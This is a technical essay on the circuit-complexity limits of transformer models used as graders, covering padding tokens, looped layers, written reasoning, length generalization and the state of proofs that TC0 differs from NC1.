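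A valid proof can still be irrelevant if it relies on inputs that nobody submits. A grader of real chess games, for example, will never see the endless shuffling of queens that encodes the cup game. Back references are a less obvious case, because matching patterns that contain them is NP-complete only if the number of captured parts can grow. Nogami and colleagues note that with at most k captured parts, an ordinary algorithm can match a pattern of length m against a text of length n in time proportional to n^(2k+1)·m, and that many patterns used in practice capture only one part. It helps to translate one small instance by hand and ask whether the grader could plausibly receive it.

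People also classify the question alone and forget what the submission already shows. The port-swap task in which the submission records what each swap moved would look NC1-complete to anyone who skipped the first step of the procedure. He et al. give a useful criterion for models that score written reasoning. One pass can check a chain if each step follows, by a shallow computation, from the input and a bounded number of earlier steps. You can apply it by marking what each line of the submission depends on. This also reveals the opposite problem, a line like "after some calculation, we get", which may omit nearly all of the work.

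A model's failure doesn't prove that the job is beyond a single pass. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. With standard training, a two-layer model and a 12-layer model each got less than 1% right. They trained another two-layer model with the intermediate steps written out, then gradually removed those steps. By the end, this model was 100% accurate while writing only the digits of the answer. Standard training had got stuck before the model learned the middle digits, so a lack of layers didn't cause the failure.

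The grader may also lack information. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a model used screenshots to judge whether other models had completed tasks on a computer. It agreed with human judges on 95 of 120 tasks, while a hand-written program that read the application's state agreed on 113. A screenshot may not show clearly whether two words are in one spreadsheet cell or in two neighbouring ones, and adding layers to the model can't supply the missing information.

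A good way to catch both errors is to give the model a control job of the same format and length that is known to be in TC0. He and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to work out the result of 4 to 16 rotations without writing anything first. The models got at most 3% right when the rotations formed A5, but they did equally badly on two solvable groups of the same size, for which TC0 circuits exist at every length. Without these controls, the A5 scores would have looked like strong confirmation of the theory.

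Success on short inputs doesn't refute a limit either. He and colleagues also trained small transformers to give the running product of elements of A5 without writing intermediate text. Two-layer models stayed correct for about the first 8 elements, four-layer models for about 30, and eight-layer models for about 110. Anyone who tested the four-layer model only on lists of 20 would have concluded it had solved the problem. Testing on increasingly long inputs and comparing models of different depths avoids this mistake.

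Even a collapse in accuracy at greater lengths needs a control, because it can also happen on tasks that a constant-depth threshold circuit can compute. One such task uses A4 × Z5, one of the two solvable groups. On lists of 128 elements, the models trained without intermediate text were right only a quarter of the time. They had learned the part of the answer that depends on counting and were guessing the rest.

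## How many extra steps or layers each problem needs

A grader that can't do a job in a single pass may manage it with more computation. Its designers can add blank tokens to the input, run some of the layers more than once, or let the model write before it answers. For an input of 1,000 items, known constructions give these budgets:

| Job | Are blank tokens alone enough? | Layers, if their number may grow | Written steps |
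|---|---|---|---|
| Add up 1,000 numbers, or any other job in TC0 | Yes | A fixed number | None |
| Find the result of 1,000 permutations of five objects | No | 45 to 89 | 1,000 |
| Evaluate a formula with 1,000 operators | No | Proportional to log n | 1,000 |
| Find out whether a route joins two of 1,000 nodes | No | 38, plus a billion blanks | 2,000 to over a million |
| Find the output of 1,000 Boolean assignments, each using the one before | No | 2,000 | 1,000 |

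"No" means no fixed number of layers is enough for every input length, unless TC0 equals the class for which the problem is complete. The other figures are for particular constructions, and other constructions may need fewer steps or layers.

### Blank tokens

Blank tokens carry no information, but each one gives the model another position at which to calculate. The model processes them all at the same time as the input, so they make the computation wider but not deeper.

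*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* shows how a model can use blank padding tokens to check any statement in FO(M), the logic that describes uniform TC0. For example, the claim that no name occurs twice on a guest list becomes "for every i and every j, if i and j differ, then names i and j differ". With 1,000 guests there are a million pairs (i, j), and the construction assigns one blank to each pair. At each blank, the model looks up both names and compares them.

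To check "for every j", the blank then attends to all 1,000 blanks with the same i and computes the fraction whose comparison came out true. It compares this fraction with 1,999/2,000, halfway between 999/1,000 and 1. For "some j", the threshold is 1/2,000. Each operator in the statement takes one layer, so the number of layers depends on the statement, not on the length of the list. A statement with three variables needs a billion blanks.

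Blanks therefore let a model with a fixed number of layers solve every problem in TC0. They don't let it solve problems outside TC0, because the padded text still has polynomial length and the one-pass theorem still applies.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, use a more direct construction, with one blank for each gate and wire of a circuit. One layer copies the gates' values onto the wires, and the next adds them up at the following gates, so each level of the circuit takes two layers. They also trained two-layer transformers on parity, which the models learned with blanks but apparently not without them. Parity is in TC0, so it is the kind of task blanks should help with.

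Filler tokens should not help with permutations. In one version of the A5 experiment by He and colleagues described earlier, filler replaced the written products, and the models could only guess.

### Repeating layers

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, and the number of rounds can grow with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for long lists of permutations combines neighbouring stretches in pairs each round, so ten rounds cover up to 1,024 permutations. The method works for any finite-state machine, because the effect of a stretch of text can be written as a table that gives the final state for each starting state, and two such tables combine into one.

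Most of the layers are used to find the right partner, which is twice as far away in each round as in the one before. The model locates it by dividing position numbers, and Merrill and Sabharwal's method of division takes seven of the loop's eight layers. Nine more layers follow the loop, so 1,000 permutations take ten rounds and 8·10 + 9 = 89 layers. Merrill and Sabharwal give lower figures for ordinary transformers with a fixed number of layers, where 32 layers are enough for 107 symbols and 80 for 440,000. That is four more layers for every doubling, or about 45 layers for 1,000 symbols. When they trained transformers on hard regular languages, the depth the models needed also grew in proportion to log n.

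For connectivity, each round squares the adjacency matrix. The construction uses one blank for each choice of start, middle and end node, so a graph with 1,000 nodes needs a billion blanks. It uses 18 layers outside the loop and two in each round, so the ten rounds for 1,000 nodes bring the total to 18 + 2·10 = 38 layers. The number of blanks is a tighter limit than the depth, because a context of 256,000 tokens has room for the blanks of a graph with at most 63 nodes.

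When the number of rounds is proportional to log n, blanks and loops together solve exactly the problems in TC1, the class solvable by threshold circuits of polynomial size and depth proportional to log n. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* proves this starting from the fact that directed reachability is NL-complete. For any problem in NL, each block of blanks computes one symbol of the corresponding graph, and the loop then searches the graph. This also covers nested formulas, because NC1 lies inside NL.

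Allowing (log n)^d rounds, for any constant d, gives the class NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve very fast with a polynomial amount of hardware. Even that many rounds are not enough to evaluate straight-line Boolean code unless NC = P, which few complexity theorists expect. Evaluating the code level by level still works and takes two layers per level, so 1,000 lines that each use the previous line's result take 2,000 layers.

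*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) relates transformers to networks of computers that work in parallel and exchange messages after each round. When each computer has limited memory, all known methods for connectivity in sparse graphs appear to need about log n rounds. Researchers conjecture that no faster method exists, and they already use this conjecture to derive other lower bounds.

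Looping has also had some success in ordinary language models. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), cites a comparison between a 12-layer block applied twice and a model with 24 separate layers, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems and the 24-layer model scored 29.3, although the looped model was slightly worse at predicting text. Word problems are short, so these scores are little evidence of how looping performs on inputs that keep growing.

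### Writing before answering

Each token a model writes gives it another full pass through its layers, and the text it has written serves as memory. How much computational power this adds depends on the number of tokens.

Li and colleagues proved that log-precision transformers with fixed-point arithmetic stay inside TC0 if the number of intermediate symbols they write is proportional to log n, so in theory these symbols add no power. There are few enough possible texts of this length for a circuit to try them all in parallel. For example, ten symbols from a two-symbol alphabet can form only 1,024 texts. For each text, the circuit checks every symbol at once by testing whether the model would write it after the preceding ones. Exactly one text passes, and the circuit uses the verdict that follows from it.

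A real vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, so ten tokens can form 10^50 texts. This is still polynomial in n (about n^16.6), but so large that the argument gives no reason to think ten tokens are useless to a real model.

A model can track the cups in n written steps by writing down the arrangement after each permutation. To write line 700, it needs line 699, which is close by, and permutation 700, which is far back in the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives a way to look up that permutation. Attention computes averages, so it represents a count x at position i as x/i, and the same count has different values at different positions. The method divides the vector (x, 1, −x, −1) by i and rescales the result to length 1, which cancels the i. The inner product of two such vectors is 1 if the counts are equal and smaller otherwise,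 so attention can pick out the matching position.

For the counts 3 and 4, the inner product is 0.997. For 999 and 1,000, it is about 5·10⁻¹³ below 1, and detecting that difference takes about 41 bits. Log precision allows that many, since 41 is roughly 4·log₂ 1,000. Real models use 16-bit numbers, which are not precise enough, so a trained model has to find its place in a long list by other means.

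Four rounds of pairwise multiplication are enough to combine ten permutations, so a deep enough model could write only every tenth running product and finish 1,000 permutations in 100 lines. He and colleagues trained four-layer models to write only every kth product, and the models did no better than guessing for every k they tried above 1. Models of the same depth could track about 30 elements in a single pass when training supplied the running product at every position, so too few layers is an unlikely explanation for the failure. The sparser training signal is a more likely one.

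In Li and colleagues' construction, the model writes the value of one gate at each step, so T steps are enough for any circuit with T gates. For example, 1,000 steps are enough for a formula with 1,000 operators or for 1,000 simple Boolean assignments.

With polynomially many steps, a transformer can solve every problem in P. Merrill and Sabharwal prove this by having the transformer simulate a Turing machine, a model computer that reads and writes one cell of a long tape at a time. Each token the transformer writes records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's current position, then looks up the latest token written for that position to find what the cell contains. Polynomially many steps can't solve anything outside P, because each step is a single pass that takes polynomial time.

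Simulations of this kind use more steps than necessary. For directed reachability, Merrill and Sabharwal's takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the input length. That is on the order of a million steps for 1,000 tokens, and more for a graph with 1,000 nodes, which takes more than 1,000 tokens to describe. A depth-first search like the one Ma and Sojoudi built enters and leaves each node at most once, so it needs at most about 2,000 moves on that graph, but its vectors must be large enough to hold an entry for every node.

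### Do more steps always add power?

In November 2026, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that they do, in the following sense. Let CoT(r(n)) be the class of problems that transformers can solve with a number of written steps proportional to r(n). For any reasonable r(n) that is at least n, and any ε > 0,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)).

Merrill and Sabharwal's simulations already imply a coarse hierarchy, in which transformers can solve more problems with t⁹ written steps than with t. A Turing machine can simulate t transformer steps in time t³, and a transformer can simulate a Turing machine running for time t⁹ in t⁹ steps. The hierarchy follows because Turing machines can solve more problems in time t⁹ than in time t³.

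To narrow the gap, suppose that n steps could solve everything that n² steps can. Take a problem that n³ steps can solve, and append 1,000 asterisks to an input of 100 tokens. The original problem needs up to 100³, or a million, steps. That is only about the square of the new length, so by assumption a number of steps proportional to 1,000 is enough. A transformer can write the asterisks itself, so it can solve the original problem in about 100^1.5 steps, well within 100². Therefore, n² steps could solve everything that n³ steps can. Repeating the argument extends this to larger and larger step counts, until the result contradicts the coarse version.

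The theorem needs no unproved assumption, but it only shows that such problems exist, not that any of the grading jobs in the table needs more than linearly many steps. It also ignores constant factors, so it doesn't show whether 1,072 steps (n^1.01) are better than 1,000 for an input of 1,000 tokens. It doesn't cover budgets below n, because a model with fewer than n steps can't write enough asterisks.

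Written steps and loops are partly interchangeable. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) construct a transformer that runs its block L times for each token. It writes 1/L as many tokens as the same simulation without loops and needs a context 1/L as long. With ten loops, a chain of 1,000 tokens shrinks to about 100. The construction assumes that the input is already correctly arranged in the model's memory. Zhou and Lu haven't trained such a model, and they expect training to be difficult because, with ten loops, the text would contain only every tenth state and give no direct guidance on the nine in between.

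### Carrying a state forward

A recurrent network can track the cups without writing out intermediate steps, because it updates a state after every token. In an ordinary recurrent network, each state passes through a nonlinear function before the next update, so training on a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential steps, whereas a transformer trains on all positions at once.

Linear updates avoid most of this cost. Mohri (2026), in *Rational Transductors*, places a linear recurrence beside a transformer. Every token x has its own matrix M_x, the state changes by the rule

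h_t = M_(x_t)·h_(t−1),

and the transformer's layers read the states. Unlike the matrices in S4 and Mamba, these can carry out the swaps, so the state can track the cups. Because matrix products can be grouped in any way, a parallel computer can find all 1,000 states in about ten rounds. This is the same pairwise combination that looped transformers use, with small matrices in place of whole layers. The number of rounds grows with log n, so the TC0 limit doesn't apply.

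Many other recurrent designs put a recurrence inside each layer, so each layer has to wait for the one below. In Mohri's analysis, L such layers take about L·log T parallel steps for a text of T tokens, compared with L + log T for a single recurrence alongside the layers. With 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is about 320 steps compared with 42.

The side recurrence's matrices depend only on the tokens, so it can't use anything attention has computed, such as whom "she" refers to in "she swaps with Carl". Recurrences inside the layers can use such results, and Mohri grants that they are more expressive for the same number of parameters. The side recurrence's matrices also have to be small, because the work of multiplying them grows with the cube of their size. Mohri uses states of 4 to 32 numbers, while a transformer's vectors contain thousands.

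Models that revise their own text can carry a state in it. Some diffusion language models start from noise and can rewrite any token repeatedly. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LED*, prove that polynomially many revisions are enough to solve every problem in NC1, even if the text has constant length. This fits the cup game, which requires remembering only the position of one cup. Other diffusion models cannot change a token once they have filled it in. With constant-size blocks and a number of steps proportional to log n, they can solve only problems in TC0.

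### What carries over to longer inputs

All these constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, and for written reasoning there is a theoretical reason to doubt that it does. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) study an idealised learner that sees all examples up to length n, including the written steps, and picks a simple transformer that fits them. A problem counts as learnable if, once n is large enough, that transformer is also right on much longer inputs.

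The learning model comes from *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), which guarantees success on any problem expressible in C-RASP, a small programming language. C-RASP programs count the positions with a given property and compare the counts. Kraus and colleagues prove that if C-RASP can express every step of a chain of thought, the problem is in TC0, however long the chain is. On a problem outside TC0, the learner therefore keeps failing at some test lengths, no matter how long its training examples become.

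In the cup game, a list of 1,000 swaps contains only ten different swaps, each appearing about 100 times. The difficulty is that to write line 700, the model must find the 700th swap among many identical ones, even though it may have trained only on lists of up to 30 swaps.

The theorem's weight depends on how well C-RASP predicts the results of real training. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) tested transformers on a range of regular languages. They generalized to much longer inputs on the languages C-RASP can express, but their accuracy on the others collapsed soon after the training length. Circuit classes predict results less well. In the 2024 experiments, transformers failed on several languages in AC0 but succeeded on majority, which is outside AC0.

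The theorem also assumes a fixed alphabet and standard position encodings. Kraus and colleagues show that the ceiling no longer applies if the alphabet can grow. They label each item of the input with a unique signpost token, so the model can search for "item 700" by name. They also have the chain record each change as a pair of old and new values. If the record for one memory cell contains 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1, the cell has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it now holds 1. The model can work this out by counting, without identifying the latest entry. With both techniques, the learner can learn any computation using a chain only a constant factor longer than the computation itself.

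A real model has a finite vocabulary, but it can also read only a finite amount of text. If the limit is N tokens, N/2 signposts are enough. The ceiling for a deployed model therefore depends largely on how the text is formatted. Numbered lines are a kind of signpost. So are distinct node names, which may be why the models of Ran-Milo and colleagues could follow chains much further than in training.

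Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer models on examples of up to 30 or 50 items and tested them on inputs up to twice as long. On permutations of five objects, models with signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the old and new values improved accuracy further. Signposts also helped markedly with Boolean formulas. These gains extend the length by at most a factor of two, while the theorem covers unlimited lengths.

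The same formats helped three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, without further training. In one test, the models read code that repeatedly assigned constants to variables and had to name the final values without any written reasoning. Comments such as "node_b: 1 -> 0" made them much more accurate. Finding a variable's last assignment is an AC0 problem, so the comments helped the models with something a single pass could already do in principle. Whoever prepares submissions for a grader can easily add line numbers and old values.

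### Direct answers and reasoned ones

He et al. measured how much open models depend on their written reasoning. They had four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters reason about mathematics problems, then replaced the reasoning with filler and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder school competition.

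Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. Given only the first half of its reasoning on the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3-32B got 33% right, and the answer already appeared in that half for 38% of the problems. In the final pass, the model was therefore mostly reading off a result that the earlier text had produced.

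Without written reasoning, the models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, and the largest model solved the most. But nobody knows which of these problems have shallow solutions, and a model that has learned to reason first may do badly when it has to answer immediately, even on an easy problem. The drop in accuracy therefore measures how much these models rely on written reasoning, but doesn't show that the problems lie beyond TC0.

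On A5, where the theory does make a prediction, writing out steps helped less than one might expect. Qwen3-32B named the right final orientation for 62% of lists with four rotations and 29% of lists with eight. Beyond eight rotations, none of the Qwen3 models got more than 7.5% right. Limiting the reasoning to fewer than 512 tokens eliminated the benefit. A few hundred tokens should be plenty for four rotations, so the models used their steps inefficiently.

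Reasoning also helps models judge code. In the test on 400 real programs described earlier, high reasoning doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on short runs, and a grader that has to confirm a stated output faces the same task. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) tests verdicts directly by asking models which of two pieces of code is better. Models that reason first clearly outperformed those that don't, and the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B beat models of up to 70 billion parameters trained specifically as judges. These are different models, so their training may account for part of the gap.

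The gap may narrow. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A month earlier, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Neither result conflicts with the limit on a single pass. If 45 layers are enough in principle for 1,000 permutations, models that fail on a list of two have much room to improve before depth limits them.

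## How secure the assumption is that these problems lie beyond TC0

Most of the limits described so far would fail if TC0 turned out to equal NC1, L, NL or P. As of early December 2026, nobody has proved or disproved any of these equalities. *TC0 wires*, an August 2026 summary of the problem, treats TC0 versus NC1 as open. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, Fortnow (2026) lists those on theoretical computer science, and none of them settles the question.

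The assumptions differ in strength. Because each class contains the one before it,

TC0 ≠ NC1 ⟹ TC0 ≠ L ⟹ TC0 ≠ NL ⟹ TC0 ≠ P.

Nobody has shown that any of these arrows can be reversed. If someone found constant-depth threshold circuits for the five cups problem, the limits for permutations and formulas would disappear, but the limit for graphs could survive because L might still be larger than NC1. The limit for straight-line Boolean code is the safest, since it fails only if all five classes from TC0 to P are equal. In that case, any polynomial-time computation could be done in a constant number of parallel rounds.

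The assumption is also safer because most of the limits need only the claim that no uniform TC0 circuit family solves the problem. Researchers who study circuits usually aim for the stronger claim that no TC0 family does, uniform or not. The scrambling argument for random lists of permutations, however, needs the stronger claim.

### Reasons to believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1

If TC0 = NC1, extra depth would stop being useful beyond some fixed point. Threshold circuits of some fixed depth d could then multiply lists of permutations of five objects. Barrington's translation turns each input bit into one of two permutations, which takes at most a NOT gate, so depth d + 1 would be enough for every problem in NC1, including those that now seem to need depth 100 or 1,000. In AC0, and in threshold circuits without negation, each extra level makes new problems solvable at polynomial size. Most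 complexity theorists expect the same of TC0.

The other reason is that nobody has found such circuits in about four decades. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because small circuit classes have repeatedly turned out more powerful than expected, as Barrington's theorem and the circuits for division showed.

### Why a proof is hard

To prove that a function has no small circuits, researchers usually find a property of it that no function with small circuits has. For example, fixing most of the inputs of a small AC0 circuit at random usually makes its output constant. Parity still depends on every remaining input, so it has no small AC0 circuits.

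In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that most such proofs share two further features. A computer can test the property in time polynomial in the size of the function's truth table, and a random function is fairly likely to have it. They called these proofs natural.

A natural proof against TC0 would also break some pseudorandom functions, which are functions chosen by a secret key that no fast algorithm can tell apart from truly random ones. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed functions that TC0 circuits can compute and that are pseudorandom if certain problems in number theory are hard. Given a natural property that excludes TC0, an attacker could write out part of an unknown function's truth table and test for the property. The test would distinguish the two kinds of function because random functions often have the property and Naor–Reingold functions never do.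 If the Naor–Reingold functions are secure enough, no natural proof can show that any problem lies outside non-uniform TC0.

This barrier depends on unproved assumptions about cryptography. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects new algorithms to break some cryptosystems now in use. An algorithm that broke the Naor–Reingold functions would remove an obstacle to proving that TC0 and NC1 differ, but it wouldn't prove that they do, and pseudorandom functions based on other problems might replace the broken ones.

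Ryan Williams found a way around the barrier by starting from algorithms. If an algorithm can analyse circuits of some type slightly faster than trying all 2^n inputs, then some very hard function has no small circuits of that type. That function is built for the purpose, so random functions needn't share its relevant property. *Extend the nontrivial-SAT frontier past ACC0∘THR*, another problem summary from August 2026, sets the target for threshold circuits as an algorithm that decides whether a polynomial-size circuit of depth three ever outputs 1, and beats brute force by more than any polynomial factor.

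Such an algorithm would prove that some problem in NQP lies outside TC0. NQP is the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve in slightly more than polynomial time. No such algorithm was known in August. Finding one still wouldn't settle whether TC0 equals NC1, because problems in NQP may be far harder than anything in NC1.

### How close the known bounds come

The simplest interesting case is depth two, where one layer of threshold gates feeds a single final gate. Chen, Tal and Wang (March 2026) used Williams's method in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* to raise the lower bound on the number of gates from just below n² to n^(2.5−ε), for any ε > 0. This was the first improvement in a decade. Their algorithm estimates how often the XOR of two such circuits outputs 1, in time 2^(n−n^Ω(ε)), a little less than 2^n.

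The hard function is in E^NP, the class of problems solvable in time 2^(O(n)) on inputs of length n with access to an NP oracle. This class is thought to be far larger than P. Yet nobody can rule out that depth-two threshold circuits with n³ gates, using a separate circuit for each n, compute everything in E^NP.

*TC0 wires* and *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (November 2026) describe the other leading bounds. In the table, a weight lets an input count more than once, and the bounds marked "about" omit powers of log n.

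| Circuits | Hard function | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 2, any weights | One in E^NP | n^(2.5−ε) gates |
| Depth 2, any weights | One in P | about n^1.5 gates and n^2.5 wires |
| Depth 3, small weights | One in P | about n^1.5 gates |
| Any constant depth d | Parity | n^(1+c^(−d)) wires, with c ≈ 2.41 |

These bounds are all fixed powers of n, while TC0 allows any power. Even so, a slightly better wire bound for the right problem would be enough to prove that the problem lies beyond TC0.

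Eric Allender and Michal Koucký showed this in 2010 for evaluating Boolean formulas, but the idea is easiest to see with permutations. Suppose TC0 = NC1, and suppose circuits of some constant depth can multiply n permutations with n³ wires. Multiplying a million permutations then takes 10^18 wires. If the list is instead cut into 10,000 blocks of 100, each block takes 100³ = 10^6 wires, so the first round takes 10^10 wires and leaves 10,000 permutations. Two more rounds of the same kind reduce these to one. The new circuit is three times as deep but has only about 10^10 wires, or n^1.67. With blocks of 10, it takes six rounds and about 10^8 wires, or n^1.33.

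Using smaller powers of n as block sizes brings the exponent as close to 1 as one likes, and the depth stays constant. So if TC0 = NC1, then for every ε > 0 there are circuits of some constant depth with at most n^(1+ε) wires. To prove that TC0 ≠ NC1, it would therefore be enough to show that, for one fixed ε > 0, no constant depth suffices with that many wires.

Lijie Chen and Roei Tell lowered the target further in 2019. Each round shortens the list of permutations, so later rounds can use larger blocks with the same number of wires. With at most 10^8 wires per round, the blocks can contain 10 permutations in the first round, about 32 in the second and about 178 in the third, and a fourth round completes the computation. As the depth grows, the exponent in the wire count approaches 1 exponentially fast. To separate NC1 from TC0, it is therefore enough to prove, for every c > 1, that some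 NC1-complete problem needs n^(1+c^(−d)) wires at all sufficiently large depths d.

This bound has the same form as the one Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved for parity in 1997 with c ≈ 2.41, but the values can differ greatly. For a million inputs and depth 10, the 1997 bound exceeds a million wires by only 0.2%, while c = 1.1 would give about 200 million wires.

*TC0 wires* calls this "the sharpest known cliff between a routine calculation and a major separation". That is probably too optimistic. A more careful calculation for parity can't reach the target, because parity has circuits with n^(1+b^(−d)) wires for some fixed b > 1. Hatami, Hoza and colleagues (2022) proved a bound of similar size for a function that AC0 circuits one level deeper can compute with O(n) wires. The existing methods therefore give such bounds even for very easy functions. To reach the target, a proof would have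 to use a property that distinguishes NC1-complete problems from these functions.

### What changed in late 2026

Two of the year's results concern classes that contain both TC0 and NC1, so they can't separate TC0 from NC1. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) reports that the October release included a proof that L = RL = BPL, where RL and BPL are the versions of L that allow coin tosses and a small chance of error. OpenAI followed with a computer-checked proof, according to an update to Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). The result makes TC0 = L slightly harder to believe, since that equality would now mean that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve every problem that coin-tossing programs can solve with logarithmic memory.

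The other result is William Hoza's proof that NL = UL, whose abstract appears in ECCC's *All reports in year 2026* (2026). UL contains the problems that a guessing program with logarithmic memory can solve when at most one series of guesses leads to yes. Hoza assigns weights to the nodes of a layered graph so that the lightest route is unique. A seed of logarithmic length determines the weights, so there are polynomially many seeds to try. The proof changes what we know about directed graphs but does not change the limit on checking them in a single pass.

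VP ≠ VNP looks more relevant because it is a circuit lower bound. The circuits are algebraic, meaning they add and multiply numbers to build a polynomial. Anthropic and then OpenAI proved on 23 November that polynomial-size algebraic circuits cannot compute the permanent. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) compares the two bounds, which are 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) gates for Anthropic and 2^(Ω((log n)^(5/4))) for OpenAI. Anthropic's bound grows like n^((log n)^(1/3)), which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but slowly. If the hidden constant is 1, it passes n^10 only when n is above 2^1000.

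An algebraic circuit must produce the right polynomial, while a Boolean circuit only has to be right when every input is 0 or 1. For example, x² and x are different polynomials, but they agree on 0 and 1, so a Boolean circuit can use either one. A lower bound for algebraic circuits therefore doesn't automatically apply to Boolean circuits. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the Boolean counterpart is that polynomial-size circuits of depth (log n)² cannot solve all counting problems such as the permanent. VP ≠ VNP does not imply this. Even if it did, the permanent would lie outside non-uniform TC0, but NC1 and TC0 could still be equal.

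The next day, Weis derived a bound for ordinary Boolean circuits from one of the theorems in OpenAI's work proving that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Zhou (2026) explains the derivation in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*. The bound applies to deciding whether a list of 2^w words, each 2w bits long, has no repetitions. For w = 10, the input has 1,024 words of 20 bits each, or 20,480 bits. For an input of N bits, circuits of two-input gates need at least on the order of N·(log N)^η gates, for some constant η > 0. The best previous lower bound for any function in P was about 4N, so nobody could rule out that linear-size circuits solve every problem in P.

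But the hard problem here is the guest-list check from the previous section, which lies inside TC0 because comparing all pairs at once takes only constant depth, though more than linear size. The bound carries over to the wires of threshold circuits, since a threshold gate with m wires can be replaced by a number of two-input gates proportional to m. It still falls short of the Allender–Koucký target, because N·(log N)^η is eventually smaller than N^(1+ε) for every ε > 0, and because the target requires an NC1-complete problem.

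The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the most serious warning. The hypothesis says that for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. 3-SAT asks whether a formula that joins many three-part OR conditions with ANDs can be true. Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999, and researchers derived many other hardness results from it. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes time

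(n + m)^(O(1)) · 2^(O(n·log log n/√log n)),

where m is the number of conditions. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the hypothesis is false.

The algorithm does not bear directly on TC0 versus NC1, because its running time is still nearly exponential, while ordinary programs multiply permutations and evaluate formulas in linear time. It does give a circuit bound through Williams's method. One can write a circuit with s gates as a 3-SAT formula with about s more variables, so a faster 3-SAT algorithm also speeds up the analysis of small circuits. Zhou cites the resulting bound, on the order of N·√log N gates for a problem in E^NP. The bound is again far too small, and the problem too hard, to separate TC0 from NC1.

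It is hard to say how much confidence in TC0 ≠ NC1 should fall now that such a widely used assumption has failed. Zhou also lists recent refutations of two hypotheses about the time needed to find cliques (groups of nodes all linked to each other) in graphs. All of these hypotheses were precise claims about running time, and a modest saving was enough to refute them. If the hidden constant in the new 3-SAT algorithm is 1, the exponent falls to n/2 only when n reaches 2^256.

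Speedups of that kind are already known, and they are consistent with TC0 ≠ NC1. A circuit can use a lookup table to combine log₂ n permutations at once instead of two. The table has 120^(log₂ n) entries, or about n^6.9, which is still polynomial. A million permutations then take 5 rounds instead of 20. In general, the number of rounds falls from log n to about log n/log log n, but it still grows with n. To refute TC0 ≠ NC1, someone would have to stop the growth completely. This makes the assumption more secure than ETH was, though Barrington's theorem shows that improvements that large do happen.

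Some of the surprises showed that a problem was harder than expected. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2, but the true value is 9/4.

Experts also disagree about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that one now feels "not far". Eight days later, Fortnow repeated in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime, because there is no good approach. Such a proof would make the limit on comparing loop-free programs unconditional, but it would not separate TC0 from NC1, since both lie inside P.

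### What needs no assumption

Some tasks are certainly beyond a single pass, including the earlier examples of computing the permanent and judging programs that run for exponential time or use polynomial memory. Eric Allender proved this for the permanent in the 1990s. The same result shows that uniform TC0 is smaller than PP, the class of problems that ask whether more than half of exponentially many cases give the answer yes.

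For PP, the following argument is enough:

1. Suppose uniform TC0 contained PP. Since PP contains P, the classes TC0, P and PP would all be the same.
2. A vote over exponentially many cases would then take only polynomial time. So would a vote whose cases are themselves votes, because a polynomial-time program could replace the inner votes first. The same is true of any fixed number of levels.
3. Take any exponential-time problem and add exponentially many blanks to its input. Relative to the longer input, the problem takes polynomial time, so by step 1 uniform TC0 circuits solve it. Relative to the original input, these circuits are exponentially large, but their depth is still constant.
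4. Each threshold gate in such a circuit is a vote over at most exponentially many wires. By step 2, a program can evaluate the whole circuit in polynomial time.
5. Every exponential-time problem would then be in P, which contradicts the theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns.

Step 4 requires uniformity because the program must compute the wiring of a circuit that is too large to write down. So the argument doesn't cover a grader that receives a separate expert rubric for every input length.

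In code review, a grader may have to judge a claim such as "this function returns True on more than half of its possible inputs". For loop-free Boolean functions, judging such claims is PP-complete, so no log-precision grader can judge all of them correctly in a single pass.

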